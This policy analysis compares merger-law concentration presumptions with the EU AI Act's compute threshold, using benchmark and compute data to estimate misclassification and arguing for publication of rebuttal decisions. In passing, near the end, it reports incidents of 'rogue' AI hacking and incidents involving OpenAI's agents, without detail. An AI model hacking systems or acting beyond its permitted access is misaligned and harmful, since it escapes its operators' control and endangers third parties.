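Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025) reached a similar conclusion using simulated mergers in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*. The agencies' 2023 thresholds produced fewer false negatives than the previous thresholds but far more false positives, and a test based only on the rise in the HHI might work better than either set. In a simulation, though, the economist's assumptions about competition determine which mergers count as harmful.

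The level of the HHI may still matter if the main worry is that the remaining firms will coordinate prices, which is easier when there are few of them. Coordination is hard to predict in individual cases. Kwoka points out in *Closing the Gap in Merger Enforcement* (ProMarket, 2023) that it does not suddenly become likely at any particular number of competitors. He thinks this helps explain why enforcement has been weak when three to six firms remain.

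### Why the error rates are uncertain

Retrospectives can only study mergers that happened. The missing ones are not a random selection, as FTC figures in Nocke and Whinston's online appendix show. They give the percentage of mergers that the FTC acted against among those it investigated in depth between 1996 and 2011:

| HHI after merger | Rise of 0–99 | Rise of 100–199 | Rise of 200–299 | Rise of 300–499 |
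|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,800 | 0% | 35.4% | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 0% | 55.6% | 45.5% | 75.0% |

Some of these percentages are based on only a few mergers, but the FTC acted more often when the rise in concentration was large. According to Kobayashi and Muris (2023), companies responded to most government challenges by abandoning the merger or selling assets to settle. The highly concentrating mergers that went ahead unchanged were therefore often ones where an investigation had found reassuring evidence. A retrospective study of those mergers will make highly concentrating mergers as a group look safer than they are, and the presumption look less accurate than it is.

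Bhattacharya and colleagues tried to correct for this. Among completed mergers, those that met the 2023 presumption raised the merging firms' prices by only 0.2 percentage points more than other mergers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the correction, the difference was 2.7 points. But the correction relies on the model and on just ten challenged mergers, none of which went to court.

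The choice of which mergers to study can bias the results in the opposite direction. Economists tend to pick mergers that attracted attention, and journals may prefer striking results. Collections such as Kwoka's therefore probably contain too many harmful mergers, which makes the presumption look more accurate than it is. The packaged-goods study avoids this problem by including every large deal, but its results may not apply to other industries. Most of the older retrospectives cover a few industries, such as airlines, hospitals, petrol and consumer products.

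Market definition is another source of error. Bhattacharya and colleagues based their product markets on categories from NielsenIQ, a market research company, and their geographic markets on local television areas. An agency might have drawn narrower boundaries, for instance by separating premium from cheap products, so some mergers that look unconcentrated in the study might have met the presumption in court.

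The results also depend on what counts as harm. Kwoka's test counts price increases, and the 56% and 83% accuracy rates treat even a tiny increase as harmful, but American law forbids only mergers that may *substantially* reduce competition. A small measured increase may also be noise. When the economists who studied packaged-goods mergers assigned random dates to them, they still found price changes, although these were smaller on average and centred on zero.

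A merger can also harm customers without raising prices. In the packaged-goods study, the merging firms sold 6.4% less on average, and their products were available in 2.7% fewer shops. Some of them cut prices and still sold less, typically after dropping brands. Judged on prices alone, these mergers would seem harmless or even beneficial, although some customers could no longer buy what they wanted.

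### Mergers too small to report

Since 1976, US law has required companies to report many mergers before completing them, but not the smallest. A merger below the notification threshold can still be illegal, and in a small market it can greatly increase concentration, but the agencies may never hear of it.

The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after Congress raised the reporting threshold to $50 million in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became much more common among them. This suggests that companies had previously avoided some mergers because they would have had to report them. Wollmann measured the number of mergers, so his result does not show how many were harmful.

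In a 2023 study cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found larger price changes after pharmaceutical mergers below the reporting thresholds than after those above them. Bhattacharya and colleagues' own sample leaves out deals below $280 million, so it may miss some of the most harmful mergers.

A lower HHI threshold would not help with mergers that nobody reports. Italy's delegates told the OECD roundtable that their competition authority can now examine mergers below the notification thresholds if there are signs of harm.

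### The dispute over the presumption's economic basis

In 2015, Ginsburg and Wright argued that the presumption had lost its economic support. The Supreme Court had relied on studies from the 1950s and early 1960s that found higher prices and profits in more concentrated industries. Chicago School economists, who were sceptical of antitrust intervention, later argued that an industry may be concentrated because its best firms have lower costs or better products, and that high profits will attract new competitors. If so, a correlation between concentration and profits does not show that a merger would do harm.

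Hovenkamp and Shapiro, in *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof*, replied in 2018 that the presumption needs only two economic ideas: losing a significant competitor in a concentrated market will probably increase market power, and such markets often have significant barriers to entry. They find much less evidence for the Chicago School's view that small firms compete as effectively as large ones and that new firms enter promptly when prices rise. They think the case for the presumption has become stronger because economies of scale now matter more in many industries, which makes it harder for small firms to compete. The merging firms can rebut the presumption by showing that entry is easy in their particular market.

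They also answer the complaint that market shares depend on how the government defines the market. A court can check whether other reasonable definitions change the shares much. If they do, it can ask which definition best reflects how closely the merging firms compete.

Other scholars still reject the presumption. In *Replacing the Structural Presumption*, Kaplow (2022) says it has only a "superficial appeal" as a way to identify harmful mergers. The US Department of Justice and the FTC side with Hovenkamp and Shapiro, calling the presumption "analytically sound" in a joint note.

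The critics are right that concentration is a poor predictor on its own. A structural forecast gets the direction of price changes right for 56% of packaged-goods mergers, hardly better than guessing, and the level of the HHI, which is half of the usual test, seems to add little. But Ginsburg and Wright's conclusion that courts should drop the presumption goes further than the data support. Large increases in concentration predict higher prices, especially after correcting for the mergers that agencies stopped. This evidence compares prices before and after actual mergers, so the Chicago School's objection to comparisons between industries does not apply.

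Hovenkamp and Shapiro's defence is therefore strongest for mergers that raise concentration a lot. In the corrected packaged-goods estimates, mergers that added more than 200 points raised prices by about 3.3 percentage points more than those that added less than 100. Mergers that added between 100 and 200 points showed no such difference, although the estimate is imprecise. Since 2023, the US agencies have presumed harm from mergers in that range if the market is concentrated enough.

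Bhattacharya and colleagues know of no standard economic theory behind the 30% market share threshold from *Philadelphia National Bank*. But in their corrected estimates, mergers that gave the merged firm more than 30% of the market raised prices by 3.6 percentage points more than mergers that left it with less than 10%.

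## How often does a compute threshold misclassify AI models?

The compute presumption should be easier to check than the merger presumption in one respect. Researchers reviewing a past merger have to estimate what prices would have been without it, whereas anyone with access to an AI model can test what it can do. But most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so we usually don't know how far above or below the threshold the best models fall.

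### What counts as an error

The AI Act's presumption is about capability, so an error means misjudging whether a model matches the most advanced ones of its time. Risk is a separate question, so it is still correct to exclude a mediocre model that criminals use for fraud and to include a leading model that nobody has misused yet.

It is unclear how close a model has to come to the best ones to count as having high-impact capabilities. In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, published a proposal for identifying such capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines contain no minimum score. The law sets no cut-off, so anyone calculating an error rate has to choose one.

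### A two-by-two table

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of AI models and tracks their capabilities. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150.

Epoch's figures, which cover models released up to May 2026, include both a score and a compute estimate for 21 models from 2025 and 2026. The table below sorts these models using a cut-off score of 145. That is generous, since the best models reached it in spring 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 a year later.

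| | Score of 145 or more | Score below 145 |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | 2 | 4 (false positives) |
| **Below 10^25 FLOP** | 5 (false negatives) | 10 |

At face value, the threshold did badly. Four of the six models above the threshold fell short of the cut-off, and five of the seven models that reached the cut-off were below the threshold. Overall, it classified 12 of the 21 models correctly, or 57%. Forecasts based on market structure in the packaged-goods study were almost equally accurate, at 56%, but the similarity is a coincidence because the sample of models is badly skewed.

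Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish enough details for Epoch to calculate the compute, but developers of closed models mostly don't. Epoch lists at least 35 more models from the same period that score 145 or higher but have no compute estimate, including every model that scores above 150. If all 35 were above the threshold, it would have missed 5 of 42 capable models (12%) and sorted 84% of the enlarged sample correctly. If all were below, it would have missed 40 of the 42.

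The first figure is probably much closer to the truth, because 25 of the 35 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have plenty of compute. But some of those 25 are small models, and most of the other ten come from Chinese developers that may have used less compute.

The choice of cut-off also changes the result. These are the counts for the same 21 models under other cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Above threshold, qualifies | Above threshold, falls short | Below threshold, qualifies | Below threshold, falls short |
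|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 140 or more | 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Score of 150 or more | 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Within 3 points of the best model at release | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Within 5 points | 4 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Within 8 points | 6 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The last three rows are closer to the comparison the law requires. If a model within five points of the leader counts as matching it, the threshold caught four of the eight models that qualified. If the allowance is eight points, no false positives remain, but there are ten false negatives.

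Small differences in score shouldn't carry much weight, however, because Epoch's confidence intervals are often about ten points wide. Only two of the seven models at 145 or above, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, have intervals entirely above the cut-off. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for the index in November 2026, so recalculated scores may differ from these.

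The compute estimates are even less certain. Epoch AI labels its figures for three of the six models above the threshold (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max) "speculative". For GPT-4.5, an Epoch list from about mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the newer data give 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much.

That older list also shows why a bigger sample is not necessarily better. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often estimated a model's compute from its benchmark results. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Worse, they are useless for testing the threshold, because they assume the relationship between compute and capability that the test is supposed to check.

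### False negatives since DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced the best-known early case. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute specified in the EU threshold. V3 was some way behind the best models, but DeepSeek then trained it further to produce R1, a reasoning model. Such models work through a problem at length before answering. R1 came out in January 2025 and was only three points behind OpenAI's o1.

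Several Chinese models have come close since then:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 142.8 (o1) | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 | 142.8 (o1) | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | 148.8 (o3-pro) | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 | 150.2 (GPT-5 Pro) | 5 |
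| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 6 |

The o3-pro score comes from Epoch AI's separate data on the pace of progress, where scores differ slightly from those in the main table.

On a strict reading of "match or exceed", none of these models is a false negative, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and always by at least four. On a looser reading, R1 and Qwen3 are the most plausible false negatives. Two of the three later models in the table scored higher than both, but all three were further behind the leading models of their time.

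OpenAI's small reasoning models may be better examples. Epoch thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, given their size. Yet o4-mini scored 146.9 on its release in April 2025, almost level with the leader, o3, at 147.3. In September 2024, o1-mini scored slightly higher than o1-preview, a larger model released the same day. Missing such models would do less harm than missing R1, because OpenAI also has larger models above the threshold and must have the staff and procedures to evaluate them. But the duties in Article 55 apply to each model separately, so o4-mini would not automatically get the same scrutiny as o3.

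DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is harder to classify. Epoch estimates its compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold, and had not given it an index score by May. The EU total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the model is over the threshold if Epoch's estimate leaves out even a modest amount of that compute.

### False positives above the threshold

GPT-4.5 is the clearest false positive among recent language models. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as the largest model in its GPT series. It scored 137.7, about five points behind o1 and two behind R1, which had used roughly a hundredth of the compute by Epoch's newer estimate. Epoch's Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Even so, rebutting the presumption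 would have been difficult, because a five-point gap is within the margin of error and the Commission would have expected very good evidence for a model at up to 38 times the threshold.

On the numbers, Mistral Large has a better case for rebuttal. The French company Mistral trained it with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and released it in February 2024, before the AI Act's duties applied. It was five points behind GPT-4, which was nearly a year old. A rebuttal procedure makes sense for a model that barely crosses the threshold and trails an old competitor.

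Most models above the threshold fall behind as they age. By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only six of the 33 scored 140 or more, when the best model scored 149. Many of the others had been close to the frontier at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, for example, was one point behind the leader in July 2024. Such a model is correctly classified under the law, because the comparison takes place at notification. But the threshold is an increasingly poor way to identify today's most capable models, since Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

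Three of the 33, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, are video generators. Epoch had no compute figures for them and judged them to be above the threshold based on the quality of their videos and their developers' resources. The Commission has remarked that video models have a narrower range of capabilities, which suggests that these three could be false positives. The index can't be used to check this because it measures other abilities.

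### The American threshold of 10^26

Three models released within ten days of each other in February 2025 show how wrong the higher American threshold can be:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 | Yes |

The threshold catches the two weaker models and misses the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). The figures for the other two models are outside estimates, and Epoch's older estimate would put GPT-4.5 below the threshold as well. The threshold may also miss GPT-5, which led the index on its release. Epoch puts it at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though without much confidence.

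In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on how the company's models had improved since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Citing this post, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added on X that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many were well below 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

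These numbers include the training that follows pre-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. This answers the most obvious objection, that Anthropic had counted only part of the work. But "most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the same post observed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish concludes from the disclosure that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss highly capable models, and says this threshold left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he admits it can't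 see their data. The efficiency claim also flatters Anthropic, but a company gains little from asking for rules that would cover more of its own models.

His proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25 would bring in more Claude models only if some of them fall between 10^25 and 10^26, a range the EU presumption already covers. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence of false negatives in the United States, but not in Europe.

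Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California's SB 53 failed to cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI. SB 53 has other conditions besides compute, so the threshold isn't always the cause of a gap in the law's coverage.

### Why compute and capability drift apart

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach in one year takes about 1.7 × 10^24 the next. Some pairs of models in Epoch's data roughly fit this rate. For example, GPT-4 scored 126.0 in March 2023 after about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.7 with a seventh of the compute, a gain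 of nearly fivefold a year.

General progress in efficiency does not by itself produce errors under the AI Act. If every developer became six times more efficient each year, the order of the models would stay the same, and those with the most compute would still be the most advanced. A false negative appears when one developer is much more efficient than the leaders, as DeepSeek was with R1 and as Anthropic believes it is now. General progress matters more to people who worry about a fixed level of danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. The compute needed for such an ability can fall far below 10^25 FLOP without any model being misclassified in the Act's sense.

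*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses the widely shared view that many innovations help little at small scale and more as compute grows. If so, a developer with ten times the compute of one below the threshold gains more from the same discovery, which makes false negatives rarer than the average rate of progress suggests.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, can add a lot of capability for little compute. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 mainly this way. Epoch estimates that the extra training took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6% of V3's total, and raised the model's score by nearly seven points.

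Anthropic's data show the same thing at a larger company. They give each model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists these figures alongside Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
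| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Labs measure prediction loss with their own code, so the Claude and OpenAI figures can't be compared, but the pattern holds within each company.

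The EU counts most of the compute used for reinforcement learning, but its threshold treats every FLOP alike, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

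**Reasoning at the time of use.** A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them. The extra time takes computing power whenever someone uses the model but adds nothing to its training compute. Epoch tested GPT-5 at settings from minimal to high reasoning effort, all using the same model, trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that compares models should therefore test each at its highest practical setting, although a provider trying to rebut the presumption would prefer a lower one.

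A distilled model owes much of its ability to a parent model, whose training compute the EU does not count toward the distilled model's total. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it made its mini models, but distillation would be an obvious way for a model of that size to approach o3's performance. Distillation also undermines the use of total compute as a measure of a developer's investment, because the developer of the small model may have paid for none of the parent's training.

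**Synthetic data.** Microsoft relied heavily on model-generated text to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Phi-4 scored 131.2 after about 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Llama 3.1 405B, which took 41 times as much compute, scored 129.1. Phi-4 was nowhere near the frontier, so it was not a false negative, but a similar gain in a larger model could produce one. Some of the advantage may be superficial, because synthetic exercises can resemble test questions, and training on them may improve benchmark scores more than performance in ordinary use.

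### Is compute still a useful first filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies, instead of regulating individual models by their training compute. Heim and Koessler accept many of the same weaknesses but regard compute as a first filter, to be followed by closer evaluation. Epoch AI calls compute a "useful proxy" for capability, citing the link between compute and benchmark results.

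A first filter can tolerate false positives because the next stage should remove them. GPT-4.5 and Mistral Large are therefore weak evidence against Heim and Koessler, provided that evaluation or rebuttal works. False negatives are more serious because nothing prompts anyone to look at the model. For the American threshold of 10^26, the data from 2025 and 2026 support Hooker on this point. The threshold misses most of a leading developer's models, including some that advanced the frontier, so it does not work as a first filter.

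Her criticism is less convincing so far for the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No model that clearly led the index is known to have been below it. The nearest exception is o1-mini, whose compute is a guess and whose lead over o1-preview was less than a point. The EU threshold has missed some models close behind the leaders, and the Commission can designate those individually. The threshold's margin is shrinking, though, as Kimi K2.5 scored within six points of the best model with 58% of the threshold compute.

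Anthropic's accounts partly support Ball's proposal. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Besides training, that money pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so a company can spend enormous sums while using less than 10^26 FLOP to train each finished model. A rule based on total spending would easily have covered Anthropic. It might have missed a more frugal developer with a model like R1, and the regulator would still not know which of a company's models to examine first.

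## Who gets to see why a rebuttal succeeded or failed?

A successful rebuttal means the authority judged that the presumption was wrong about a particular merger or AI model. If authorities published the outcome of every rebuttal, outsiders could count false positives instead of estimating them from shop prices or benchmark scores. They could also check years later whether the authority had decided correctly.

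### American mergers

When a merger reaches court, the judge publishes an opinion that outsiders can read. It gives the market shares, describes the firms' evidence and explains why the evidence succeeded or failed, with some confidential figures removed. We know about Secoma's erratic sales and Heinz's underused factory from such opinions.

In a typical year, companies report about 2,000 mergers to the US agencies, which investigate only 2% or 3% of them in depth. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the 1976 law that requires these reports, forbids the agencies to disclose them, even in response to freedom-of-information requests, unless the material is relevant to a legal proceeding. If an investigation ends in a settlement, the agency publishes the terms with an explanation. If the firms convince the agency that their merger is harmless, it usually closes the investigation without saying why, so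 successful rebuttals leave a poorer public record than failed ones.

Agencies occasionally issue closing statements. In 2006 the Justice Department explained why it would not challenge Whirlpool's purchase of Maytag, although the two companies together had a very large share of American sales of washing machines and dryers. It expected foreign manufacturers such as LG and Samsung to sell more, thought that big retailers could resist price increases, and accepted the companies' evidence of cost savings. Readers could later compare this reasoning with what happened. The economists Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg reported in 2013 that the merger had raised prices considerably for dryers and somewhat less for dishwashers, but not for washing machines or refrigerators. The merged company also lost market share in all four categories, which fits the department's prediction that competitors would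 grow.

When an agency drops a case without a closing statement, it may take a lawsuit to discover that the agency made a mistake. In 2012 JELD-WEN, a door manufacturer, bought one of its two American competitors in doorskins, the moulded panels on the front and back of hollow doors. The Justice Department investigated the merger twice and took no action either time. A customer, Steves and Sons, then sued JELD-WEN. In 2018 a jury found that the merger had broken the law, and in 2021 an appeals court upheld an order to sell a factory. Steves could sue the company, but American courts do not normally review an agency's decision to drop a case.

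The FTC filled part of this gap in 2013, when it published statistics on its in-depth merger investigations from 1996 to 2011. It named no companies, but it reported how many affected markets it had and had not acted in, sorted by HHI and number of competitors. For some investigations it also recorded whether customers had complained, whether company documents predicted harm, and whether entry was easy.

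For most of this period, the agencies' guidelines presumed harm if a merger added more than 100 points and took the HHI above 1,800. Nocke and Whinston's figures on FTC enforcement, which cover the same years, are therefore the closest thing to a public success rate for rebuttals made to an agency. Among investigated mergers that took the HHI to between 1,800 and 1,999, the FTC did not act against 44.4% of those that added 100–199 points, 54.5% of those that added 200–299 and 25% of those that added 300–499. These rates are rough because the FTC may have dropped some cases for other reasons, such as a lack of staff, and the figures leave out presumed mergers that it never investigated in depth.

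The guidelines' line at 1,800 did not have a consistent effect. When a merger added between 200 and 299 points, the FTC took no action in slightly more cases just above the line than below it, although the numbers are small. But when a merger left one or two firms with almost the whole market, the FTC nearly always acted.

Outsiders also used the data to discover a change in policy. Kwoka's figures on mergers that left more than four significant competitors show that the agency became more lenient before it changed its published HHI thresholds in 2010. But the data stop in 2011, so they can't show how often firms persuade the agency under the 2023 guidelines.

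### EU mergers and digital platforms

The European Commission normally ends a merger review with a formal decision, so it has fewer opportunities to drop a case silently. It announces each notified merger in the EU's Official Journal and invites comments. EU merger law requires it to publish the decisions it makes after in-depth investigations, and in practice it also publishes those it makes after only an initial review, including unconditional clearances. Anyone can therefore read its reasons for clearing the merger of Arçelik and Whirlpool despite their high market shares.

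Companies can ask the Commission to remove business secrets before it publishes a decision. The published version often replaces an exact market share with a range, such as 20–30%. Agreeing on the deletions can take months. Decisions under the simplified procedure contain hardly any analysis. Researchers can still collect the clearances as well as the prohibitions, which is impossible in the United States.

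Customers, suppliers and competitors with a sufficient interest can also ask the Commission to hear them before it decides. If the decision directly and individually concerns them, they can challenge it in the EU courts. Impala, an association of independent record companies, challenged the Commission's 2004 clearance of a merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann. A lower EU court annulled the clearance in 2006, partly because the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The Commission then had to investigate the merger again, and cleared it a second time. In 2008 the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment.

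Article 44 of the Digital Markets Act also requires the Commission to publish its decisions on designating gatekeepers, including the parties' names and the main content, while protecting confidential information. The rule covers both successful and failed rebuttals. Opera could therefore read the Commission's reasons for not designating Microsoft's Edge and challenge them in court. The Commission must also publish a list of gatekeepers and their designated services.

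### What the AI Act lets outsiders see

The AI Act provides for a list but has no equivalent of Article 44. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Nothing in Article 52 requires it to publish a provider's arguments or its own decision on them, whether it accepts or rejects them. In its guidelines, the Commission commits to giving reasons in the decision, which goes to the provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* covers the legal effects of acceptance and rejection but not publication.

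The regimes compare as follows:

| | What the public sees if the firm's arguments succeed | What it sees if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| US merger, in court | A judge's opinion | A judge's opinion |
| US merger, before an agency | Usually nothing | A lawsuit or a published settlement, unless the firms abandon the merger |
| EU merger | A clearance decision | A prohibition, or a clearance with conditions |
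| Digital Markets Act | A decision | A decision |
| AI Act | No required publication | The model's name on a list |

Readers could learn little about rebuttals even from a complete list. It would include models whose providers' rebuttals failed, models whose providers never contested the classification, and models below the threshold that the Commission had designated. It would omit models whose providers' rebuttals succeeded, models below the threshold that the Commission had not designated, and models above it that providers had wrongly failed to report and the Commission had not discovered. Someone who compared the list with Epoch AI's compute estimates might notice that a large model was absent, but those estimates are too uncertain to show why. A model's disappearance from the list would be a stronger clue that a rebuttal had succeeded, since a model stays classified while the Commission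 considers the provider's arguments.

No such list can be confirmed on the Commission's website, although the duties for new models have applied since August 2025. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for a first version. The Commission's page on the article links to the guidelines but not to a list, and unofficial reports of a first list in May 2026 can't be traced to a Commission publication. The Commission's press release from the summer of 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions a "first list", but it names more than 180 organisations that signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Cornelißen reported that in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

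Some disputes about classification may never produce a decision. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. A provider and the Office could agree in such a dialogue on how to count a model's compute. If the result was below 10^25 FLOP, there would be no presumption to rebut. This resembles the private discussions in which American firms persuade an agency to close an investigation.

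### Does the 2026 procedural regulation help?

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules on hearings, access to files and confidentiality under the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) applies to evaluations of models under Article 92 and proceedings that may lead to a fine under Article 101. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its stated scope does not include decisions on rebuttals under Article 52.

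Providers have more specific procedural rights when they face a fine than when they attempt a rebuttal. In a case about a fine, a provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without deletions, provided they keep it confidential. For a rebuttal, a provider relies on the general right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a hearing and access to the file, but no minimum period for a reply and no special access for outside experts.

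Two provisions of the regulation, on calculating and setting time limits, may still apply to Article 52 because their wording covers any time limit under the AI Act. If the Commission gave a provider a deadline to comment on a draft rejection, for example, it would then have to consider the provider's ability to exercise its right to be heard. The provider could also ask for more time. But the regulation is based on the Commission's power to make rules for evaluations and fines, so a provider could not be sure that a court would apply it more widely.

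The regulation doesn't require publication either. It lets the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in a decision, which would be a sensible step before publishing an edited version. Third parties get one narrow right. If a company that builds products on someone else's model complains about that model's provider, the Commission must let it comment before closing the resulting case. Competitors have no such right when the Commission accepts a rebuttal.

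A competitor could still try to sue, as Opera did. EU law gives it two months from the decision's publication or, if the decision isn't published, from the day it learned of it, but this is little help to a competitor that never hears of the rebuttal. Members of the public can request Commission documents under the EU's access law, but the Court of Justice has let the Commission presume that disclosing documents from a merger file would harm commercial interests and investigations. The Commission would probably want the same presumption for AI files.

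### What secrecy protects

The case for confidentiality is stronger for AI models than for most mergers. To rebut the presumption, a provider may have to describe its architecture, training techniques and data processing, which its competitors would like to know. It also has to notify the Commission before the main training run, so immediate publication could reveal a model it has not announced. If providers expected the Commission to publish everything, they might submit weaker evidence or accept the classification to avoid disclosure. Publishing detailed results from tests of dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse a model.

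Embarrassment is a weaker reason for keeping a rebuttal confidential. A company may not want to say publicly that its new model is less capable than the leading models, but its customers would benefit from knowing. Most providers publish benchmark scores at release anyway, and a competitor could learn little about how to build the model from the compute figure alone.

Preparing public versions would also take time from the AI Office's small staff. But the extra work should be small if rebuttals are as rare as the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests.

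Complete secrecy does more harm. A provider that wants to contest the presumption can't learn from earlier cases how far behind the leaders a model has to be for a rebuttal to succeed. Nobody outside the Commission can check whether it treats a European developer more leniently than an American or Chinese one. The Commission also loses the chance to have outside researchers point out its mistakes.

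The Commission could protect most of the sensitive information the way it does in EU merger decisions. It could give compute as a range, summarise the benchmark results, leave out the training methods and delay publication until the model is released. If the provider cancelled the model, the Commission could publish an anonymous entry after a year or two.

### The minimum record for estimating error rates

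Full decisions would be best for learning how the Commission reasons, but researchers need much less to estimate how often the presumption is wrong. For each model above the threshold, the following would be enough:

- the dates of the notification and of any decision
- training compute in broad ranges, such as 1–2 × 10^25 FLOP
- whether the provider contested the classification, on what ground and with what result
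- the model's actual or forecast performance compared with the leading models at notification
- its results on a common set of tests after release

The last item would show whether the Commission had accepted a forecast that turned out to be too pessimistic.

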